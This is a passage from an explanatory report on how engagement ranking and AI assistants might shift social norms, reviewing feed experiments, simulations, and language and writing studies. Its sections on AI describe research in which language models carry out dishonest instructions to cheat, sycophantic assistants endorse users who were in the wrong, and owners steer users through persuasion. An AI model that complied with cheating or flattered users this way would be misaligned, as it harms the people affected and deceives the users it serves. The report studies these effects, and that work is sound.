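These effects are far larger than the two-degree changes in people's own feelings in the best feed experiments, partly because participants knew nothing about the network except what the feed showed them and answered immediately afterwards. On a real platform, people also have friends, memories and other sources. The experiments are good evidence that people infer norms from a feed, but they do not show how far a ranking algorithm shifts those norms, because both feeds were fixed sets of tweets.

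Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the original paper's first three studies. The reported effects remained after he corrected the error, so the error did not cause them. His check used the original data and did not test the effects on new people.

### Learning from likes

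Ranking may also affect what people write by changing the response their posts get. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users whose outraged posts received more likes and shares became more likely to express outrage later. This pattern alone could have another cause, such as a scandal that makes outrage both more frequent and more popular for a week. However, two experiments with 240 people in total supported the view that the feedback itself has an effect.

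Users also matched the level of outrage around them. The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* reports that likes and shares had the strongest influence on people in politically moderate networks. If that holds generally, a platform's rewards could have the most effect on groups that were calm to begin with.

This kind of learning does not require a ranking algorithm, because friends can also reward outrage in a chronological feed. Ranking can strengthen the learning by showing an outraged post to more people, who then give it more likes. The 2021 study did not vary the ranking, so it does not show how much of the learning would disappear without ranking.

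### Creators and the supply of content

People who post for a living, or to win votes, have more reason than most to learn what spreads. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". The ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Experiments could therefore find little short-term persuasion even while the supply of information steadily gets worse.

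An ordinary comparison of feeds would miss much of this. Suppose outraged posts make up 10% of what creators write, and ranking gives each of them 20% more views than a calm post. Every month, creators then adjust their output to match the share of views each style received.

| Time | Outraged posts in a chronological feed | Outraged posts in a ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
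| After 6 months | 24.9% | 28.5% | 3.6 points |
| After 12 months | 49.8% | 54.3% | 4.5 points |

An audit at the end of the year would find that ranking adds 4.5 points of outrage. But the supply of outrage would have risen by 40 points by then, and someone who switched to the chronological feed would still see most of that increase. Real creators would adapt less neatly because they have convictions and reputations. Calm posts might also regain an advantage once outrage became common.

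Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure how quickly creators adapt. Munger goes further and argues that the audience's feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Neither argument has enough direct evidence to support it. The Polish party told Facebook's researchers that it had turned to negative posts, but that is one example. An assessor would want records of what many creators posted before and after a change in ranking, and the same records for similar creators whom the change did not affect.

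### The Bluesky experiment

The most direct test of whether ranking changes perceived norms took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Brady, Doyle and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*. They recruited 2,000 active American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

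- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of platforms such as X and Facebook;
- a chronological feed, which served as the control;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users.

The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Kellogg Insight at the university's business school, reports a 57.3% rise after the election for political posts alone, so the figure near 80% probably describes outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language.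 If a reader's chronological feed matched that average, a 57.3% increase would mean just under 40 political posts in every 100.

Participants on the engagement-based feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. They were less accurate in judging how acceptable other people found toxic posts, but the two accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which means users thought other people were more tolerant than they actually were. Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it actually was.

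Kellogg Insight's version is more likely to be right. Northwestern's own article says the direction of the error surprised the researchers, whose earlier work had led them to expect that people would overestimate tolerance. Kellogg Insight also gives Brady's explanation that toxic posts often provoke a fight, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. Anyone relying on this result should confirm its direction and size in the *Nature* paper.

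If that version is correct, the ranking made people think their network was more hostile but less accepting of toxic posts. A survey covering only hostility would have suggested that aggression was becoming the norm, even though participants believed their network disapproved of it more than it actually did.

The ranking did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly any of them engaged with toxic or highly emotional posts on any of the feeds, which left little room for a decrease and made a small increase hard to detect. Perceptions may not affect conduct much, or the effect may take longer than eight weeks to appear or occur mainly among the few people who write most of the toxic posts.

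The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, and improved their judgement of what others found appropriate. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more. Northwestern and Kellogg Insight describe the feed's design differently. According to Northwestern, it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, while Kellogg Insight reports that it involved no decisions about content and only reduced the influence of extreme accounts. If Kellogg Insight's description is accurate, a platform could reduce toxicity without labelling any post as toxic.

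Bluesky is also an unusual setting. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara et al., 2025) found low toxicity and mostly left-leaning users there. On a platform with more hostile posts, a ranking algorithm has more of them to amplify, and readers might see fewer objections to them. The experiment shows that ranking can distort what people on a working platform believe about one another. With 2,000 people over eight weeks, it could not show whether those beliefs later changed Bluesky's norms.

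### Why trials of individuals can miss the effect

In most feed experiments, participants' friends keep their usual feeds. Suppose the number of insults a person writes each month depends on her own feed and on everyone else's:

insults = 2 + 0.1 × (1 if her feed is ranked, otherwise 0) + 1 × (share of other people's feeds that are ranked)

| Her feed | Everyone else's feeds | Insults a month |
|---|---|---|
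| Ranked | Ranked | 3.1 |
| Chronological | Ranked | 3.0 |
| Chronological | Chronological | 2.0 |

A trial that switches a few individuals compares the first two rows and finds an effect of 0.1. That is the correct estimate for switching a few individuals, but changing the whole platform would have an effect of 1.1, because her friends would also calm down and give her less to react to. In reality, the effect through other people could also be negative, for instance if some users write insults to stand out and stop once everybody does it.

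The gap also arises because creators have little reason to adapt to a small trial. An author with a million readers won't change style because a few hundred of those readers have joined one, so participants still see posts written for the existing ranking. The Bluesky team could change which posts its 2,000 participants saw, but a group that small could hardly change what the network's authors found worth writing. Short trials make this worse, because authors need time to learn a new style and communities need even longer to stop punishing something they used to punish.

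People's choices about using a platform have a similar problem. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A student states the lowest payment she would accept, and if a randomly drawn offer is higher, she is paid that amount and deactivates her account. The method was designed to make honesty the best strategy, since naming a false price could only lose her a deal she wanted or commit her to one she didn't.

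The students answered under three conditions. In the table, a positive number is the average payment they would require, and a negative number is the average amount they would pay.

| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only I leave | $55 | $47 |
| I leave, after the other participating students at my university have been asked to leave for payment | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students leave, including me | −$24 | −$6 |

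The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for the whole group to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the reversal to the harm of being left out. In their model, a product's value to one user when others have it equals the value to her of its existence minus her welfare as a non-user. For TikTok, −24 − (−79) = 55, so being the one student without it lowers the average user's welfare by about $79. When the researchers asked users who would prefer a world without their platform why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. With non-users included, the average payment to have everyone leave TikTok was $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

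The researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which exclude non-users less, and the average user still wanted those apps to exist. The wording of the questions is therefore less likely to have produced the reversal. The main weakness is the sample, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part. The group departure was also only a possibility, which students in the Instagram survey gave a chance of about 45%.

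This finding concerns whole platforms rather than rankings, and the study did not measure norms. But it weakens the argument that people who keep returning to a feed must be better off for it, because each person may be responding sensibly to everyone else being there.

### The case against blaming the ranking

Some researchers think that networks and human choices would produce much of the hostility without any ranking. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested this idea on a simulated platform with 500 users. Each user was a copy of a language model with a persona based on a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users could write posts about news headlines, repost others' posts and follow one another.

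The simulated platform soon developed three familiar problems. About 92% of follows connected users on the same side of politics. The most-followed 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, which they described as more extreme than a real company would accept.

| Change | Most followers any user had | Partisan sorting | Link between partisanship and influence |
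|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 92% of follows on the same side | Weak |
| Newest posts first | 56 | Not reduced | Stronger |
| Widely shared posts moved down | 132 | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Opponents' posts moved up | 188 | Little change | Little change |
| Empathetic and reasoned posts moved up | 168 | 87% on the same side | Much weaker |
| Share and follower counts hidden | 190 | Little change | Little change |
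| Users' biographies hidden | 192 | Little change | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media. People share what provokes them, those shares determine whom others discover and follow, and the resulting network determines what everyone sees next. If so, changing how posts are ranked would help only modestly.

The simulation supports part of this conclusion. Larooij and Törnberg write that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms, but in the original version the software filled half of each user's timeline with strangers' posts selected for high engagement, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. Only the version that showed the newest posts first removed this ranking without substituting another selection rule, and there the largest following fell by almost three-quarters. In this simulation, ranking caused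 much of the concentration of attention, but partisan sorting persisted without it. The changes to ranking affected only half of the timeline, so the results do not show the most that redesigning a whole feed could achieve.

A simulation can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that they produce it on real platforms, where something else might have the same result. A language model playing a committed Republican may also act out a stereotype from its training text and refuse to follow Democrats more consistently than a real person would. Two other models gave broadly similar results for the original platform, but they may share the stereotype. The simulation tracked follows and reposts, not what users believed others approved of, so it provides no direct evidence about norms.

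Simulations are more useful when their results are compared with experiments on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that includes a researcher at Meta, simulated 13,835 users and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. The team compared its results for adding news to feeds with a similar study of people, and the effects went in the same direction. This is some reason to use simulations to choose which designs to test in an expensive trial.

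Evidence from real platforms also supports the view that people bring hostility with them. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 election year, and that the most hostile and politically uniform networks magnified those events. A cross-country survey, *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies*, found that the same status-seeking people are hostile online and face to face. Mosleh and colleagues' finding that low-quality news attracted extra likes even on Mastodon, which has no engagement ranking, also supports this view.

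The findings about events don't exclude an effect of ranking. An election can explain why hostility rose in November, while ranking affects how much of it people see on any given day. In the Bluesky experiment, all three groups lived through the same election, so the election cannot explain the differences between them. But the findings do mean that if a platform changes its ranking in September and its users are angrier in November, we can learn almost nothing about the ranking by comparing the two months.

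### Designs that could settle the question

To include the effects of friends on one another, researchers can randomise whole communities, such as discussion groups or universities, and change the feed of every member in half of them. The communities should have few ties between them, or the effects will leak across. This design needs many more people than an individual trial, because members of a community resemble one another and each adds less new information:

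effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (members per community − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of variation that lies between communities rather than within them. With 200 communities of 500 people and a ρ of only 0.02, the divisor is 10.98, and 100,000 participants provide about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. Adding communities therefore provides far more information than enlarging them.

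Researchers can separate the effect of a person's own feed from the effect of other people's feeds by varying how many members of a community switch to a new feed. They might randomly assign communities to have none, half or all of their members switch, and choose the members at random in the half-switched communities. They could then measure the effect of other people's feeds by comparing members who kept their old feed in the half-switched communities with members of communities where nobody switched.

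A company that plans to change its ranking for everyone can learn much of this from a staggered rollout, in which communities receive the change in random order over several months. At each date, it compares communities that have the new ranking with those still waiting, so an election or a scandal affects both groups. This design works less well for studying creators, since many write for a national audience and will start adapting before the last community switches. To study them, a platform could apply a new ranking to the posts of randomly chosen creators and record how their later posts change.

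The follow-up should last at least a year and continue after the old ranking returns. In Bicchieri's model, a norm has two stable states, so a brief change to the ranking might have no effect until enough people expect the new behaviour, which might then persist without the new ranking. Researchers should survey people about both kinds of expectation each time, and measure what they post as well as what they see.

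| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Switching communities has a much larger effect than switching individuals | Ranking works largely through other people, and individual trials understate it |
| Both have the same small effect | Individual trials are a fair guide |
| Expectations change but behaviour does not, even after a year | The feed distorts perceptions without moving the norm |
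| Feeds differ clearly, but neither expectations nor behaviour change | Networks and human choices matter more than ranking |
| Behaviour stays changed after the old ranking returns | The new norm sustains itself |

Outside researchers could attempt a small version of this experiment on Bluesky by recruiting whole communities instead of scattered users. On the largest platforms, only the company can assign feeds to everyone in a community. But companies often release changes in stages and may already have records of who received which ranking and when. European regulators could request those records under the Digital Services Act. The records would work for this test only if the order of release was random, or at least unrelated to how hostile each community already was.

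## Testing whether AI assistants change norms

An AI assistant would have to change norms differently from a social media feed, because its users read text it generates instead of a sample of other people's posts. It answers each person in private, where nobody else can object to a bad suggestion. One company's assistant also gives similar answers to millions of people, who may all change in the same direction without having met.

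A change in norms could reach people who never use an assistant. If half the staff in an office accept the same suggested phrases in their emails, the other half read those phrases every day. They may conclude that their colleagues write this way and believe people should. Bicchieri's definition of a norm includes both of these expectations.

Critics make three claims that need separate evidence: assistants make people's language and ideas more alike, they change how people treat one another, and the models form conventions among themselves. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments or records of ordinary life, and very little of it covers what people expect of one another.

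### From chatbots into speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous" far more often than people did. The same words soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but writers may have pasted in the chatbot's sentences, so the increase doesn't show that people had started using these words themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied speech instead in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). The current version of their paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. Software removed the episodes that sounded scripted.

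The study estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Use of this mix closely followed use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted use of "delve" after the release. If the mix predicts that "delve" will appear in 2.5% of episodes and it appears in 3.6%, its use is 44% higher than expected.

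| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after the release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | not given |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology podcasts is the firmest result, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. Other words support it, since 28 of the 36 that ChatGPT favoured most became more common in these podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. When Yakura and colleagues reran the analysis with earlier, false release dates, they found no similar acceleration, which counts against the rise being part of a trend already under way. But sports podcasts showed no rise, and words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

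The later fall in the use of "delve" is better evidence about norms than the rise. Use fell well below its expected level, whereas a fading habit would only have returned it to that level. It fell furthest in the general sample, where it had hardly risen. By then newspapers and social media users were discussing "delve" as a sign of machine-written text, so people who had never adopted the word may have begun to avoid it. Newer models also use it less, which could explain part of the fall. If people now think less of a speaker who says "delve", a norm has formed against the chatbot's style, but only a survey of people's expectations could confirm that.

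A separate experiment tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles, then described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

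Random assignment makes this good evidence that people absorb a chatbot's words without noticing. The shift was about as large as those found in conversations between people, so a chatbot may influence vocabulary no more than a person does. The test came only minutes after the game, so the shift may not last. People also have little reason to resist a word like "mug", and words that signal class, faith or politics might be harder to shift.

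### Suggestions in someone else's style

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI suggestions lead people to write in the style of one culture. The paper appeared in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and randomly gave some of each group inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a celebrity, a festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave.

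Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they had AI suggestions. They chose Western topics, including Western foods, more often and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions made both groups more productive, although the Americans gained more. An Indian employee who writes in English for American clients might welcome both effects.

The experiment shows what people submit when suggestions are on, but not whether they learned a new style, because each person wrote all four pieces under one condition and the text included any suggestions they accepted. It was also small, with only 24 Indian participants writing unaided. Even so, the leave request shows how a norm could begin to change. A manager who receives fifty assisted requests may start to find the older, more formal kind strange, and staff who write without assistance would then have a reason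 to adapt.

### How alike the answers are

If different assistants gave very different answers, people who used different products would be less likely to converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models' answers differ, using more than 70 models and reporting 25 in detail. The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. They used only requests with many good answers, because similar answers are not a problem when a question has only one good answer.

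They measured likeness by cosine similarity. In its simplest form, this treats a text as a list of word counts:

similarity = sum of (count in text A × count in text B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

The "length" of a text here is the square root of the sum of its squared word counts. For a text of four different words, it is √4 = 2.

| Pair of texts | Shared words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" | 3 | 3 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75 |
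| "Time is a river" and "Bake the bread slowly" | 0 | 0 |
| "Time is a river" and "Our years flow past" | 0 | 0 |

The last pair expresses much the same idea but scores zero. Researchers therefore apply the same formula to embeddings instead of word counts. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Jiang and colleagues found that when a model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both were Qwen models from the same developer. The researchers warn that people who repeatedly see such similar answers may come to think more alike.

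Whether these scores are high depends on what they are compared with. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, such as one for a metaphor about time and one for a description of a phone case, so low scores were to be expected. In the first row of the small example, two quite different metaphors score 0.75 because they share a topic and a sentence pattern. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the same problem in the real data. They used answers from 43 of the original models and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas.

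| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests | not given | 61% |

Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request. Not all of it does, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The original models also tended to choose the same idea, comparing time to a river in 90% of their 2,150 metaphors for it.

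Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and that no one has measured how often people today would do so if given the same request. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than those of the people they learned from. Schaeffer's team ran a small online pilot to collect human answers but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

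The wording of a request also affects how often models give the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. An auditor should therefore word requests as real users do and have people answer the same requests under supervision.

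Even a firm finding about models would apply only to their output. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment on people's work by Doshi and Hauser (2024), which found that generative AI improved individuals' creativity but made their work less diverse as a group. A writer could reasonably welcome the help, and only someone who read many of the pieces would notice the loss of diversity.

### Delegating dishonesty

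The evidence on conduct concerns how people behave when a machine acts for them and after a machine has advised them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments on people who had a machine act for them. Participants instructed an agent to do a task in which cheating paid. A common laboratory task of this kind pays people more for reporting a higher die roll.

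Participants requested more cheating when they could steer a machine without telling it exactly what to do, either by choosing its training data or by setting a broad goal. This held whether they chose to delegate or had to. A likely explanation is that people who would not write "report a six every time" are more willing to choose "maximise profit" and leave the details to the machine.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. People did not always request more cheating from the machine, but language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

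The amount of cheating depends on both requests and compliance:

share of tasks with cheating = share of people who request it × share of agents that comply

With invented numbers, suppose 30% of people request cheating.

| Agent | Agents that comply | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 12% |
| Machine | 90% | 27% |
| Machine with an explicit ban | 50% | 15% |

Cheating more than doubles from the first row to the second, although the people giving the orders are no less honest. This happens because human assistants sometimes refuse, and refusal is one way people enforce a norm. An employer who is never refused may eventually conclude that nobody objects. The experiments do not show whether employers draw this conclusion, because they measured instructions and compliance but not what people came to believe about others.

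The results for language models describe systems available in 2025 or earlier. The effect of vague goals may last longer, since it depends on how people behave. An assessor can test a current system by giving it the same dishonest instruction many times, with and without a ban on dishonesty. The assessor should also check how often the system's interface lets users set a goal without specifying the means.

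### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Training assistants on users' approval rewards flattery, as an earlier section explained. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery affects people who have quarrelled with someone. *Science* published the study in March 2026, but two of its three experiments on people had already appeared in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

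The researchers first tested how often 11 models endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the community had decided that they were. The models took the user's side in 51% of these cases. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict. The test therefore counts every disagreement with the forum as flattery, though some could be fair. The result held when paid raters replaced the forum as the standard.

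Three experiments then compared a reply that endorsed the user's actions with one that criticised them. The effects in the table are differences on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
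| Live chat about the participant's own quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The live chat is the most realistic of these and had the smallest effects. Participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past. Endorsement lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about 10% (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75 points). As an extra check, the researchers analysed participants' letters to the other person, in which 50% apologised or admitted fault after endorsement, compared with 75% after criticism.

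Participants also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to return to the assistant. Labelling a reply as AI-generated made people trust it less but did not protect them from its influence, so such labels are unlikely to solve the problem.

The main weakness is that the study had no groups that received neutral advice or no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read replies meant to be neutral as mild endorsement. Without those groups, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them conciliatory. If criticism accounts for much of it, the study is also evidence that a frank assistant can do good. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter later published in *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish a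 causal link but says that questions of method and interpretation remain.

A three-week experiment has since added the missing comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant talked to it every other day and answered surveys after each session, each week and at the end. As the title indicates, flattery affected how people felt about dealing with others, which suggests its effects can build up with use. The trial measured people's attitudes to their own relationships, and three weeks is short compared with years of use.

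Assistants can also do good by contradicting people. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The next section discusses what such persuasion means for politics.

None of this shows that a norm about apologising has weakened. A person who feels justified in one quarrel may still believe that most people apologise and should. The norm would weaken if she came to expect fewer apologies from others, or if her friends stopped thinking worse of her for not apologising. No one has yet shown that people apologise less in everyday life than they did before AI assistants became common.

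### Conventions among the models

Models increasingly exchange messages with one another, for instance when one company's software agent negotiates with another's. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether groups of models can agree on a convention without a leader. It used the naming game, a long-established method for studying how people and simulated agents come to share a word.

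1. The software pairs two agents from the population at random.
2. Each agent picks a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its own recent games and uses it in the next one, with a new partner.

The populations repeatedly settled on a single name, even though no agent could see what the whole population was doing. An early match makes both agents more likely to repeat the name, which makes further matches more likely.

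The winning name was often predictable. When the list was the whole alphabet, agents with no history already favoured "A", and the populations settled on it. But a population can also lean strongly towards one name when its members show no preference individually. The paper calls this collective bias. It can arise if agents respond unevenly to experience. For example, if they drop "Q" after one failed match but "M" only after two, "M" becomes more common with every round, even though their first choices were evenly split.

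The supplement to the paper gives results for lists of two names, with 40 runs for each.

| Names | Winner | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

The paper counts all four as collective biases. The first three are beyond doubt, but the fourth could be due to chance, because 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

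Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents, which used a rival name in every game whatever their partners did. A large enough group of them can overturn a convention that everyone else follows, while a small group changes little. A simplified rule shows why there is a threshold. Suppose everyone in a large population says "Q", and each ordinary agent picks whichever name its partners used more often in its last five games. A committed group then starts saying "M" every time.

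| Committed agents | Share of all choices that are "M" each time memories refresh |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10%, 11%, 11%, and no further |
| 25% | 25%, 33%, 40%, 49%, 61%, 78%, 94% |

If 10% of the agents are committed, an ordinary agent has less than a 1% chance of meeting three or more of them in five games, so almost nobody switches. With 25%, the chance is about 10%, and each agent that switches raises the chance for the rest. The threshold under this rule is about one sixth of the population. Language models don't follow such a simple rule, and the size of the committed group needed to switch them should also depend on which name they already favour.

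The experiment provides little evidence about people. Its agents were copies of the same kind of model, their only goal was to score points, and no humans took part. Their agreement is also a convention rather than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because an agent uses the common name only to match its partner, and nothing in the game requires it to believe that others think it ought to. A convention among models will not necessarily spread to people, even though people also form conventions and sometimes yield to stubborn minorities.

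The result matters more for testing the models themselves. A company that tests each agent separately and finds no bias can't conclude that a thousand of them working together will have none, so it should also test them in groups. Copies of one model may share mistakes as well as preferences, which a later section considers. Testing whether such conventions spread from agents to people would require another experiment. People would join a population of agents that has already settled on a name, then play only with other people. The convention will have spread if they keep using the agents' name and teach it to newcomers.

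### Looking for a norm in an office

A workplace is a good place to test the whole chain, because colleagues know one another and have views on how each should behave. Suppose a company with 60 offices plans to add writing suggestions to its email program. It could turn the suggestions on in 30 randomly chosen offices a year before the rest, using the staggered rollout described in the previous section, and survey all staff, including those who never use them.

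| Measure | Example | What a change would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Emails written with suggestions on | Leave requests become shorter and more direct | The tool changes what people send |
| Emails written with suggestions off | Staff write the same way unaided | People have learned a habit |
| Guesses about colleagues | Staff believe that more colleagues write directly and think others should | The perceived norm has moved |
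| Reactions to the old style | Managers now rate a long, formal request as unprofessional | People enforce the new style |

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment covers the first row, and Yakura and colleagues' covers the second, but only for single words. For the last row, researchers could show managers the same request in both styles, with the sender's name removed, and ask them to rate each version. The sample should include managers who don't use the tool, because a norm that affects only the tool's users may be little more than a shared habit.

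Researchers could use the same design to compare a flattering assistant with a neutral one. They could survey participants about apologising for a missed deadline and record who apologises when they miss one.

The company would have to keep the same model throughout or log every change. Yakura and colleagues could link "delve" to ChatGPT partly because a single model dominated the consumer market for about 18 months. People now use many assistants, and developers update them often, so similar studies of public data will be harder. Researchers should also watch for a backlash. If staff first adopt the suggested phrases and later mock and avoid them, an average over the year could show no change in how people write, even though the tool influenced both shifts.

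## Measuring how much influence a system's owner holds

A company that can switch on writing suggestions in 30 offices can also choose what those suggestions favour. A rough estimate of an owner's influence on its users multiplies four factors:

people changed = people exposed × effect per exposed person × share of the effect that lasts × ability to steer

The last factor ranges from 0, when the owner has no control over the direction of the effect, to 1, when the owner can direct the whole effect toward a position it chooses.

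In a hypothetical case, an assistant has 100 million users, and 10% of them ask it about a proposed road tax. The owner has made its answers favour the tax, which raises support among these 10 million people from 50% to 53%, a gain of 300,000 supporters. If one third of the effect lasts until the vote, 100,000 of them remain. In a country with 50 million voters, that is 0.2% of the electorate, enough to decide only a very close vote.

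The 3 points in this case measure how many people change sides. Most persuasion experiments instead report the average movement on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). If everyone moved from 60 to 63, the average would rise by 3 points, but nobody would have changed sides. Multiplying scale points by the number of users therefore does not give the number of people who changed sides.

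| Factor | Value in the example | How well outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | Roughly, from published user numbers; the company has exact records |
| Effect per person | 3 points | Fairly well for paid volunteers, poorly for ordinary users |
| Share that lasts | One third | From a few follow-up surveys, none of which covers repeated use over years |
| Ability to steer | 1 | Hardly at all |

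The owner's ability to steer users is the least known factor because experiments do not test it. Researchers instruct a model to argue for one side, which sets the factor close to 1 by design. An owner would have to steer people who came for something else, might notice and leave, and also hear from rivals. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major providers know little about how those companies choose their assistants' settings, how often they change them, or what the overall effects are. A factor of one half would reduce the 100,000 to 50,000, and the total would be close to zero if users abandoned the assistant as soon as it took sides.

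### Performative power

Competition authorities usually assess a firm's power by defining a market and calculating the firm's share of it. This is difficult for a free service that deals with viewers, advertisers and video makers at once. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure that does not require a market definition. Performative power is the furthest a firm could move its users' behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm:

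P = largest value, over all changes f, of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here N is the number of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm made change f. E is the average over chance, and Σ is the sum over all users.

Suppose a video site has four users and can make only two changes. The table shows how many minutes a day each user would spend on cookery videos.

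| User | Now | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cem | 20 | 26 | 5 |
| Dee | 10 | 14 | 10 |
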